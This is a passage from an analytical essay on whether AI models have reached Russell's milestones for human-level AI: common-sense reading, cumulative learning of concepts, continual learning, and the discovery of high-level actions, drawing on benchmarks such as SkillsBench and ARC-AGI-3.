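The dispute over these results is older than the models. Clark and colleagues warned in 2019 that Aristo was probably not answering questions as a person would, and that an exam designed for people might therefore not reveal the same skills in a machine. People who agree on every score can still disagree about whether machines have common sense, because they apply different criteria:

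- **Performance:** on everyday questions it has not seen before, the machine is right at least as often as ordinary adults, however it arrives at its answers.
- **Understanding:** the machine is right because of the facts that make the answer right. Its answer changes when those facts change and stays the same when only irrelevant details do.
- **Grounding:** the machine can connect words to the things they describe, for instance by recognising a situation when it sees one.
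- **Consistency:** the machine is right every time, including when someone rewords the question.

Yann LeCun holds a demanding version of the second criterion. He sees intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without prior training. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he paraphrases the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." By that standard, a model does not show intelligence just by absorbing every book on roller skating.

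On the car wash question alone, GPT-5 meets the performance criterion but not the consistency criterion. It answered correctly seven times out of ten, about the same as the human rate, but it changed its answer between attempts. Opper's human figure comes from many people each answering once, so it doesn't measure how consistent each person is. Perhaps 71.5% of people would say "drive" every time and the rest never would.

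Two other models, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, gave the right answer, to drive, but for an absurd reason. Their explanation was that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them takes energy, and that walking could therefore pollute more than driving. These models pass a test of performance but not one of understanding. The question does not test grounding, because it comes as text. To test grounding, a tester could show the model a video of a dirty car in a driveway and ask what has to move.

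Changing the facts would be a better way to tell performance from understanding. Suppose the owner says that her car is already at the car wash. A model that had only learned the answer to a famous trick question might still tell her to drive, while one that had worked out that the car must be there would now tell her to walk. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a similar experiment. The researchers made well-known logic and mathematics puzzles trivially easy and found that the reasoning models of the time could still fail them.

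Someone who judges by performance can accept this evidence and ask for a better test that includes the altered versions. Google launched a test of this kind, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. Its 544 elementary questions in text and images measure whether a model can solve a task and slight variations of it every time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models have made significant progress on the exam in six months, but it also invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

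The disagreement shrinks as tests include more variations. If a model answered every reworded and altered question correctly and gave sound reasons, a sceptic could still deny that it understood, but that would be a claim about its inner workings that no further question could settle. Grounding is different, because a model can do well on text and badly on pictures, as GPT-6 Astra apparently does. Failing to notice something in a photograph is a serious gap in a general AI, but Russell's first item is about reading, and this failure belongs under perception, which his list leaves out.

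Current models have largely met the item if it is judged by performance, but not if it is judged by consistency. Even on performance, a model can't yet build up knowledge from new books as Russell's reader would, because its weights are normally fixed after release. Performance on the Watergate task is also harder to test fairly than it was in 2019, because any current model's training data includes how the scandal ended. A fair version would need a model trained only on documents from before 1974, or a political crisis that is still going on.

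Russell was right that machines needed much better language and common sense. He described the capability clearly enough for others to recognise it when it arrived, but he did not name the mechanism that produced it. Anyone who had measured progress by his suggested remedies, for example by tracking how much knowledge researchers had encoded by hand, would have missed most of the progress. The exam scores had already risen from 59.3% to over 90% in the three years before his book came out.

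## Cumulative learning of concepts and theories

A machine that reads well can learn what people already know. Russell's second milestone is for it to build on that knowledge with its own concepts and theories. In *Human Compatible* (pp. 82–87), he illustrates this with the discovery of gravitational waves.

On 14 September 2015 the two LIGO detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, picked up gravitational waves from the collision of two distant black holes. The waves stretched and squeezed space by about one part in 2.5 sextillion, like changing the distance to the nearest star by the width of a human hair. The researchers could recognise such a tiny signal because they had already worked out its expected shape from Einstein's general theory of relativity.

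Russell considers whether a machine could take in everything that people have ever sensed and produce a hypothesis about the readings on LIGO's screens, with no theories in between. He writes that this "cannot be done". The only plausible way he knows is the one physicists took, in which each generation used earlier concepts, such as mass and force, to discover the next ones. His argument rests on the lack of a known alternative, which doesn't prove that none exists.

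LLMs can explain general relativity, but this is not a clear counterexample, because the huge amounts of data they learn from include physics textbooks. Russell points out that later scientists had only the writings of earlier ones, not their sensory experiences, so an LLM starts from much the same material as a physics student. Its success shows that a network can absorb the results of cumulative learning, but not whether it can produce the next result.

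### Knowing which facts could matter

In 2019, engineers usually chose which factors to include in a machine's model, and Russell wanted the machine to choose them itself. The relevant factors depend on what is being modeled. LIGO's model of a gravitational wave includes the masses of the black holes and leaves out the day of the week and the baseball schedule. A model of traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge should include the day and the schedule and leave out the black holes.

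He calls the missing knowledge an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). An overhypothesis describes what a reasonable hypothesis would look like. In the bridge example, it is that the time of day, the day of the week, local events, accidents, holidays and weather can all affect traffic. It doesn't specify how much each factor matters, but it makes finding out much easier.

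Suppose a city records 1,000 facts about each day, and traffic depends on two of them. There are 499,500 possible pairs, and with a year of data some wrong pairs would fit well by luck. An overhypothesis that narrows the choice to ten facts leaves only 45 pairs.

Russell notes that people can work out the bridge overhypothesis from general knowledge, without being traffic experts. Current LLMs can too, because people have written a lot about traffic. For familiar subjects, then, this half of the milestone is largely met. Progress is harder to judge on subjects nobody has written about, but one sign of it would be that the machine needs little data to learn something new.

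On that test, models' results depend on whether they are learning during training or within a session. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that models in training use data about a millionth as efficiently as humans do. Within a session, they need far fewer examples, and they are improving. A model seems to use its background knowledge much better when it learns from examples in its context window than when training adjusts its weights.

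### Inventing a concept

The other half of the milestone is forming new concepts. Russell's example is a robot that learns backgammon by watching people play. It notices that players sometimes get four moves instead of two. Using only the numbers on the dice, it could write the rule like this:

- A player gets four moves if the dice show 1 and 1, or 2 and 2, or 3 and 3, or 4 and 4, or 5 and 5, or 6 and 6. Otherwise the player gets two.

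If it can define a new term, the rule becomes shorter:

- A roll is a double if the two dice are equal.
- A player gets four moves after a double and two after any other roll.

The shorter version also predicts more. A robot that has seen every double except 6-6 has no reason to add 6-6 to the first rule, but the second already covers it. The concept is useful again when the robot learns that a game starts with each player rolling one die, and that they roll again if the numbers match. The learning is cumulative because the robot, having already defined doubles, can state this new rule in a few words instead of listing six more cases.

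Russell sides with AI researchers such as Herbert Simon, who thought algorithms could explain new concepts. Philosophers of science once disagreed, attributing new concepts to intuition, insight and inspiration. A program can discover concepts by searching through possible theories, if those theories may include definitions of new terms. Inductive logic programming, in which programs learn logical rules from examples, already did this in simple cases.

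The difficulty is the number of possible definitions. Twenty known terms can form 3.2 million five-term sequences, most of them useless as definitions. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, reduced the search by learning from its own solutions. It solved small programming tasks and saved pieces of code that recurred in the solutions as new functions. A neural network then learned which functions were worth trying on which tasks. In one series of tasks, DreamCoder built a function for finding the largest number in a list, used it to find the nth largest, and used that to sort the whole list. This was cumulative learning in Russell's sense, although the tasks were small and researchers had chosen the starting functions.

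Neural networks also form concepts, though less explicitly. Russell was intrigued that very simple learning algorithms led networks trained on images to develop useful intermediate features, such as eyes and stripes. He thought understanding how this happened might help researchers build machines that invent scientific concepts.

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that training can never give an LLM new concepts. Once the network's design, vocabulary and context window length are fixed, each setting of the weights produces a particular pattern of predictions, so the possible settings define a fixed set of patterns. Training moves the model from one pattern to another within this set, but only engineers can enlarge the set, for example by adding an external memory. Thomas compares the model to a pocket calculator, whose designers have fixed everything it can compute.

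The premise is correct, but the set of possible concepts is so large that it may already contain any that people would want. A human brain has limits fixed by its anatomy too. An LLM can write a definition of "double" in its context window and use the word from then on, which satisfies Russell's condition that new terms be available to the search. The limit on the set doesn't settle whether the model finds the useful concepts in it, which is what matters in practice.

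### Whether AI mathematics adds new concepts

The best place to look for AI-made concepts in 2026 is mathematics, where models have begun to solve problems that people had worked on for years. Nicholas Marwell, who helps lead reinforcement learning research at Anthropic, discussed these proofs in an August podcast, which 虎嗅网's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026) published in Chinese translation. The host suggested that models found some of the proofs by trying huge numbers of possibilities. Marwell replied that he would not claim models were having ideas no human could have had. He said they were combining different people's ideas into new ones, which he thought was also how most human intellectual progress happened. Because he has an interest in making his company's models look good, the limits he concedes are more informative than his praise.

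By Russell's standard, combining existing ideas can be enough to invent a concept. "Double", for example, combines "two dice" with "equal", and it is valuable because later rules can use it.

The most striking claim came in November, when Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter on AI, that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about where a certain function equals zero, and it has consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz added that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

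Shortening a proof by a factor of almost 230 is interesting here because a good concept makes a theory shorter. If Claude had defined a new mathematical object and then used it hundreds of times, that would be a grander version of "doubles". But Claude could also have shortened the proof by removing repeated steps or replacing long passages with theorems already in Lean's libraries. We can't tell from the line count which of these happened, or how much of the thinking was Alpoge's.

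Famous proofs have differed in the same way. In the 1830s Évariste Galois worked out which polynomial equations can be solved by a certain kind of formula, and developed the idea of a group, which mathematicians and physicists now use widely. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases, but their proof did not produce a concept as widely useful as the group.

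To find out which kind of proof an AI has produced, mathematicians would have to see whether anyone uses its new definitions on other problems. That takes years, and these results are a few months old at most. For now, there is good reason to think that AI can combine human concepts to solve hard problems, but little evidence either way on whether it has added concepts that others will build on.

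### What an AI can remember without learning cumulatively

An AI can also fail at this milestone by losing what it discovers. People often call this the problem of "continual learning", but it involves several different abilities.

The simplest is stored memory, which the software keeps outside the network. *Continual Learning*, an essay by Hendrycks and colleagues about the definition of AGI, gives the example of a household robot that has to remember which plants it watered last week. A log would be enough for that, but a robot could keep a perfect log and never work out that the fern by the window dries out first. The essay reserves "continual learning" for systems that learn from their experiences as well as storing them.

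Learning within a context window is more flexible but temporary. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes writing an essay with an LLM, one passage at a time. The LLM's first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the results. It then began to make good suggestions, but by the end of the session it had lost what it had learned about his style.

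*Perspectives on continual learning*, a survey of AI safety researchers, informally defines a continual learner as an agent that makes lasting updates while in use, learns new abilities efficiently from them, and does not forget its old ones. A traffic model could meet this definition by adjusting its weights every night, getting better at predicting new traffic patterns without getting worse at the old ones. It would still not be learning cumulatively if it never formed a new concept or used what it had learned to make later learning easier.

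A model can also learn cumulatively without any change to its weights. During one long session, it might prove a small theorem, use that theorem to prove a second, and use both to define a new object. If nobody saves the transcript, the model will have to start again next time.

### Why a neural network forgets

Developers keep a released model's weights fixed partly because a network that trains on something new tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first observed it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects LLMs.

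A network with only two weights can show how this happens. Suppose the network predicts delays on the Bay Bridge by adding one number for rush hour and another for a baseball game.

1. Both weights start at zero. The network trains on rush hours with a game, when the delay is 40 minutes. Both inputs are present, so the training algorithm raises both weights equally, to 20 each, and the prediction is right.
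2. The network then trains only on rush hours without a game, when the delay is 30 minutes. The game input is absent, so the algorithm changes only the rush-hour weight, from 20 to 30.
3. On the next game day, the network adds 30 and 20 and predicts a delay of 50 minutes. It has got worse at something it had already learned.

Weights of 30 for rush hour and 10 for a game would have been right on both kinds of day. The algorithm did not find them because it was correcting errors only on the second set of days, when the game weight made no difference. An LLM has billions of weights, and many of them contribute to many abilities, so changing them to improve one ability can damage others.

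IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* divides the usual remedies into three groups. One of them, replay, mixes old examples with new ones. In the bridge example, this would lead the algorithm to the correct weights of 30 and 10, but it requires keeping the old data and training on it again.

Regularisation limits changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, is a well-known example. Both weights mattered equally for game days, so such a method would limit changes to both. It might let the rush-hour weight rise only to 25 while the game weight stayed at 20. The network would then be wrong by five minutes on both kinds of day.

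Adding capacity gives the network new weights for the new task. A third weight, worth ten minutes and active only on days without a game, would make every prediction right and preserve everything the network had already learned. But the network would have learned an odd exception instead of the better, simpler theory that a game adds ten minutes to the delay.

Low-rank adaptation, which developers often use to customise LLMs, works on a similar principle. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of new ones. Transformer reports that this is cheap and works for small updates but not for large changes in skill.

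### Newer methods that change the weights

Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, pairs a small memory network with a large one whose weights stay fixed. The small network updates its own weights when something surprising happens. Nested Learning, which Google introduced in November 2025, extends the idea to many update speeds. Some parts of the network change quickly to handle the immediate context, others change slowly to capture stable patterns, and the deepest layers hardly change. A new fact can therefore affect the fast parts without immediately disturbing the slow ones.

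Google built a prototype called Hope to test this. IBM reports that Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several other designs, and was more accurate on common-sense questions. It also beat two rival designs at finding a particular piece of information in a long text. These tests measure language ability and recall over long passages, not learning on the job for months. Gabe Goodhart, a chief architect at IBM, said the results did not solve forgetting, although they suggested that spreading updates over several timescales could reduce it.

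In a June 2025 method from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an LLM turns new information into notes and then trains on them, which changes its weights. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* reports that a model with one billion weights went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to more than 70%. In another test, a larger model learned more from its own notes than from notes by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This is impressive evidence that a model can help to teach itself, but scores on new puzzles don't measure the effect on its other abilities.

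Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident than most. He says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Backpropagation is the standard way to work out how each weight in a network should change. The continual version also resets a small share of the network's least useful units from time to time, so that fresh units are always available. It was designed for a different problem, in which networks become bad at learning anything new after long training. A network that can still learn new things may also forget old ones, so Sutton's claim goes beyond what the method was designed to do. He has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously.

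A convincing experiment would give a model hundreds of lessons over several months and regularly test its old skills. If the model kept those skills and learned the last lessons faster than the first because of what it already knew, it would show cumulative as well as continual learning.

### Agents that keep notes

An agent that stores what it learns as text avoids catastrophic forgetting, because nothing overwrites its weights. *Perspectives on continual learning* quotes one method, which is to put all useful feedback in a text file and, when part of the file gets too long, move that part to a separate file of instructions that the agent can open when needed.

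This can work surprisingly well. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom the survey also quotes, found in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would look through his earlier projects before starting a new one. It might notice that a dataset had needed an unusual preparation step two months before, and plan for it. Ball struggled to see why that should not count as learning on the job.

The notes can also make a model's answers worse. *When Memories Get Good* reports that earlier models brought up irrelevant notes and that Kimi K2.5 still did, though newer models were improving. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes Claude's memory system because it can lead Claude to end an answer about fruit flies by relating it to the user's job search.

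*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* sets out the case that notes, large context windows and better models may be enough for any practical purpose, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping their wings. The history of science gives this view some support, because science also depends on notes. Newton learned of Galileo's work from what people had written down. Written notes may be a perfectly good way to build on earlier concepts and theories that someone can state in words.

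Notes are less suitable for skills that are hard to put into words. A model with fixed weights also has to reload its notes in every session, whereas a scientist doesn't have to reread textbooks every day. Repeated summarizing loses knowledge too, as it did in the coding experiment described earlier.

### The dispute between Patel, Amodei and Douglas

Patel thinks this loss is a major bottleneck. By June 2025 he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to help with tasks for his podcast, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten. They were useful, but unlike his human editors, they did not improve with practice.

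Patel compares the situation to teaching the saxophone. A child normally tries to play, listens to the sound and adjusts. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched a saxophone. No pupil would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks summaries have the same weakness even in programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes undid an improvement he had worked hard to make with it, because its summary left out the reason for the change.

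He concluded that if AI progress stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. But solving the problem would make AI far more valuable, because copies of a model could learn different jobs and pool what they had learned, which human workers can't do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 that AI could transform the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning. Ten million Nobel prizewinners who could not absorb any new information, he said, would still make many breakthroughs in biology. He also argued that longer context windows would fill much of the gap, and saw no obstacle in principle to a window of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. Reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle until reinforcement learning overcame it, he said, and he thought continual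 learning might turn out to be easier than it looked too.

These arguments are separate, and not all of them contradict Patel. A biologist who can't learn might still have brilliant ideas, but a video editor who can't learn a client's taste is much less useful. The precedent of reasoning is encouraging, but a known method working on one problem is weak evidence that one will work on another.

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that users of coding agents rarely complained that the model lacked a year's experience at the company. Patel thought this was because programming is unusual in that the existing code serves as a written memory of the work. Amodei answered that if a model can read the code and understand in minutes what would take a new employee six months, it has learned what it needed from its context window. He thought that broad training plus this kind of learning might be enough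 for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway.

They also disagreed about how far context windows can grow. Patel said that models get worse with very long windows. Amodei called this an engineering problem that can arise when developers train a model on short texts and then use it on long ones. Patel found that answer worrying in his later essay. If practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, he doubts that practice on office tasks will prepare it to run a business. Developers can have a thousand copies of an agent attempt the same coding problem, but they can't replay an election or a court case. Patel believes that models will have to learn how to handle such events from scarce real experience and store what they learn in their weights, because a context window can't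 keep growing with every user and every job.

Sholto Douglas, who leads reinforcement learning work at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast, saying in December 2025 that continual learning would probably be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The same month, Patel said he expected a company to release something it called continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

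With about a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction has not come true if it means that widely used models learn by updating their weights as people use them. Mint reported in October that the weights of released models still did not change, and Pathways AI said the continual learning available in the second half of the year relied entirely on text files and surrounding software. Google's offline method from late October is still research.

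Douglas could reasonably say that notes and context are now a satisfying enough solution. Mowshowitz predicted in February that they would become one within the year. In the August podcast with Marwell, Douglas said that he could now leave a model to work alone for one or two days, whereas 18 months earlier he had written nearly all his code by hand. That supports Amodei's view that models with fixed weights can still become much more useful. It doesn't meet Patel's standard of an AI video editor that after six months understands his preferences as well as a human would.

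The companies may also have working methods they choose not to release. Goodhart notes that customers trust a model partly because it behaves consistently from day to day, and a model that learned from every user could behave differently for each. Developers also do most of their safety testing before release, and the results would mean less if the weights kept changing afterwards. The lack of a product in 2026 is therefore better evidence against Douglas's date than against his belief that the technical problem is close to being solved.

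## Discovering new actions

Just as a concept such as "doubles" makes a theory shorter, large, reusable actions make a machine's plans shorter. Russell's third milestone is for a machine to form such actions. In *Human Compatible* (pp. 87–90), he calls this the most important step towards human-level AI.

Russell estimates that doing a PhD takes about a trillion primitive actions, the smallest steps an agent can take, such as the motor command that moves one finger to type one letter. People plan instead in high-level actions such as applying for a visa, each made of many smaller steps, and fill in the details only for the next few minutes. Russell thinks human activity has dozens of levels of these actions, which people inherit through language and culture and occasionally add to. For example, people can now travel by plane by buying a ticket, whereas in 1910 they had to do research, write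 letters and negotiate with aeronautical pioneers.

The algorithms of 2019 could plan with a hierarchy of actions if someone supplied it, but they could not build one themselves. Russell imagines a robot that knows only that it can send electric currents to its motors, and asks whether it could discover for itself the action of standing up.

Researchers can already train a robot to stand by rewarding it for getting its head further from the ground. Russell says this doesn't count as discovering an action, because the trainer must know what standing up is in order to choose the reward. He wants the robot to find out for itself that standing up is useful, since walking, shaking hands and seeing over a wall all depend on it. The same robot might then discover actions that have no name in any language because people haven't discovered them either.

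Much of what AI agents do today resembles discovering new actions but relies on existing ones. An agent that calls a search engine or a payment system is using an action that programmers built and described. One that arranges a flight, a hotel and a taxi in the right order is planning with actions it already has. When an LLM lists the steps of a visa application, it is recalling an action that people have named and written about.

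### Why a library of actions helps

Suppose a task takes 1,000 primitive steps, with ten choices at each step. There are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Now suppose the agent has a library of 20 high-level actions, each about 100 steps long. A plan then needs only ten actions, so there are 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, possible plans, few enough for a computer to search.

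This leaves out the work of building the library. Finding one useful 100-step action by trying every sequence would mean searching 10¹⁰⁰ sequences, so a single layer of large actions isn't enough. If the agent looks for useful ten-step actions first, it has only 10¹⁰ sequences to search. Once it has found 20 useful ones, it can look for 100-step actions among the roughly 10¹³ sequences of ten of them. Real learning algorithms use feedback instead of trying everything, but the number of possibilities grows the same way for them.

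A library of actions can also hinder an agent. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of this field by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors. The skill saves it from working out the motor commands each time, but fails on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent with unlimited time could always find the best behaviour using primitive actions alone, so high-level actions only save effort. Discovering them can take more experience and computation than solving the task directly, but the agent makes up for this if it reuses them often enough.

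### The options framework

In 1999 Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh gave high-level actions a mathematical form that researchers still use. They called them options. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, which contains the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking each primitive action *a* in each state *s*;
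- a termination function, β(s), which gives the probability that the option ends when the agent reaches state *s*.

For Russell's robot, an option for standing up might start whenever the robot is lying or sitting. The option's policy would turn readings from the joints into motor currents. Its termination function would be close to 0 while the robot was rising and 1 once it was upright and steady.

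To plan with an option, the agent also needs to predict where the option will end and how much reward it will collect on the way. The expected reward for starting option *o* in state *s* is

r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γ^(τ−1)R_τ]

where E means the average over everything that might happen, R₁ is the reward after the first step, and τ is the number of steps the option lasts. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With these predictions, a planner can treat "stand up" as one move even if it takes 200 motor commands, and "stand up, walk to the door, open it" as a plan of three moves.

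Option discovery means constructing options automatically. In the general procedure that Klissarov and colleagues describe, this involves setting an objective for each option and then learning behaviour that achieves it. Russell's complaint about the robot trainer concerns the first step. By rewarding head height, the trainer has already chosen the objective, and the robot only has to learn the behaviour.

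### How a machine could choose its own objectives

Researchers have tried many ways to automate that choice. Each needs a criterion for what makes an option good:

- **Bottlenecks:** a good option takes the agent to a state that many successful routes pass through, such as a doorway between two rooms.
- **Spectral methods:** the algorithm maps which states lead to which, and a good option carries the agent to regions that random movement would take a long time to reach.
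- **Chaining:** a good option ends in a state where another useful option can begin.
- **Empowerment:** a good set of options lets the agent reliably bring about many different outcomes.
- **Reward on the main task:** good options are those that help the agent earn more reward, and the algorithm adjusts all their parts towards that end.
- **Compressing recorded behaviour:** good options make it possible to describe a long recording of someone else's behaviour as a short sequence of units.
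- **Language models:** a good option is one that an LLM, drawing on what people have written, suggests or judges to be useful for the task.

Learning to stand up illustrates the strengths and weaknesses of each criterion. Being upright is a bottleneck because many activities require it. But an algorithm that looks for bottlenecks in successful routes needs some successes first, and a robot stuck on the floor has few. Empowerment favours standing because a standing robot can do more, but it also favours any set of twitches that produce distinguishable results, even useless ones.

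*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods that learn options from reward on the main task tend to fail in practice and often produce degenerate options. An option might, for example, last only one step or take over the whole task. Compressing recordings can yield standing up as an action only if somebody in the recordings can already stand. An LLM would immediately suggest standing up, but only because people have written about it, so the idea would again have come from humans.

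None of these criteria is a complete answer, though a combination might be. In 2019, Russell suspected that the advance could come at any moment, "just by putting some existing ideas together in the right way" (p. 90).

### High-level actions inside a network

Kobayashi and colleagues, a team at Google, found evidence that networks trained only to predict the next small action can form larger actions. They used two simulations, one in which an agent moved around a grid and another in which it controlled the joints of a four-legged robot called the ant. In both, the agent had to visit coloured locations in a particular order while avoiding walls.

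The researchers trained networks on recordings of expert agents doing easy versions of these tasks. The recordings contained what each expert observed and did, but no rewards and no labels for where it was heading. A simple classifier could still read the grid expert's destination from the network's internal activity. The researchers could also change the activity halfway through the network to make the agent head for a chosen colour, which took many small movements to reach.

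So far, the researchers had used their own knowledge of the destinations. They then froze the network and added a second one, the metacontroller, which learned to steer the first without that knowledge. During training, the metacontroller received whole recordings and had to help predict each action while passing on as little information as possible. It learned to send an instruction, keep it in place for many steps, and replace it when the expert changed destination. In effect, it had found the options' policies and the points where they ended.

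These units let the agent learn harder tasks, with longer sequences of destinations in unfamiliar orders and a reward only for completing a whole sequence. The original network chose one small action at a time, which gave it about a one-in-a-million chance of success, too low for ordinary reinforcement learning to work. The researchers had the learning algorithm choose among the metacontroller's instructions instead. This reached a high success rate, while none of the methods they compared it with succeeded within a million attempts.

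The result depended on the order of training. When the researchers trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually sent one instruction at the start and never changed it, so it discovered no useful actions.

The machine did find high-level actions that nobody had labelled. But the experts' behaviour already consisted of trips to coloured locations, so the metacontroller uncovered a hierarchy in the data, and Russell's robot has no experts to watch. The tasks were also small and neatly divided, and the team urges caution about how far the result will carry over to larger models.

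### Agents that write their own skills

LLM agents can store high-level actions as text. For these agents, a skill is a folder of written instructions for a type of task, sometimes with scripts or templates, and the agent opens it when needed. A skill for repairing a damaged spreadsheet, for example, might describe when to use it, what to do and how to check the result, much like the three parts of an option.

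Human-written skills work well. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that connects a model to tools and files. On 87 tasks, from finance to cybersecurity, carefully chosen skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. The skills were instructions for classes of problems and didn't give away the answer to any particular task.

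When agents wrote the skills themselves, they did worse than with no skills. The researchers asked three agents to write skills first and then solve the task using only those. Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell by 8.1 percentage points, GPT-5.5's by 11.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 11.5. With human-made skills, the same three had gained between 18.2 and 24.8 points. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, or spent too much effort writing them and had too little left for the task. In other cases it followed its own instructions, which were wrong but confidently worded.

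*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered success by an average of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark. The models differed between versions, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the tasks have changed too, so the results are not directly comparable and don't show that agents have got worse at writing skills.

SkillsBench is also a harsh test of discovery. The agents wrote down a procedure before they had tried the task, whereas Russell's robot would learn to stand by moving around. They also used each skill only on the task they had written it for, so they put in the effort of writing it without saving any through reuse. SkillLearnBench, a newer benchmark that *Evolve Where It Matters* describes, groups tasks into families with several examples of each, so a skill should have more chance of being reused.

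The SkillsBench results are therefore good evidence that the models of early 2026 could follow a good procedure much better than they could write one in advance. They don't show how well an agent could turn months of practice into a library. Even human-made skills can do harm, as with the robot and the stuck door. In the earlier version of the benchmark, they lowered the success rate on 16 of 84 tasks, by up to 39.3 points. These were tasks where the model already did well and the skill gave it conflicting advice.

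### ARC-AGI-3

Since March 2026, a set of puzzle games has been a closer match to Russell's robot, because the player gets no instructions and has to find out by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

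The score depends on how few actions the player takes. For each level, the foundation divides a strong human tester's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 100, the AI scores 1% for that level. At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, but a typical person would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates an average of 48% for the human testers on the public games.

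When the benchmark came out, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one.

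The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other also preserves its private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI found in July that two settings of this kind raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Without them, Sol had to work out the game again at every move. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general-purpose settings like these as long as testers report them clearly. But TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different harnesses, so comparing them, as many reports did, exaggerates the improvement between models.

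Under the more generous conditions, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It must have worked out the rules and then combined key presses and clicks into longer routines, rather than trying moves at random.

In its notes for one game, Astra wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of a mechanism on the screen. In another note, it recorded which cell to click to work each control. If extending a mechanism takes several clicks, as seems likely, "extend8" is a small high-level action that the model defined, named and used in a plan. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes and later added others for combat and for predicting patrols.

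These are signs of what Russell wanted, on a small scale, but the player doesn't start with anything as basic as electric currents. The foundation kept the controls few and simple so that the difficulty would lie in the logic of each game, and the game waits while the player thinks. Solutions are also short. The sixth level of one game takes about 50 actions, so one or two layers of routines may be enough, compared with the dozens Russell sees in human life.

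The games also give players little reason to build a lasting library of routines. To check that the games were novel, the foundation tested whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This stops a model from winning by reusing old solutions, which is useful for testing how it handles the unfamiliar. But it also means a routine from one game is unlikely to help much in the next, whereas standing up is valuable because it helps with so many tasks. ARC Prize says Astra's result doesn't show it is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the open-endedness of the real world.

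### Sutton's OaK programme and the library in language

Sutton wants agents to build such a library from experience. His proposed design, which he presented in 2025, is called OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, and gives Oak Lab its name. In keeping with his essay "The Bitter Lesson", it leaves the choice of subgoals to the agent instead of building in human ideas about them. The agent repeats five steps for as long as it runs:

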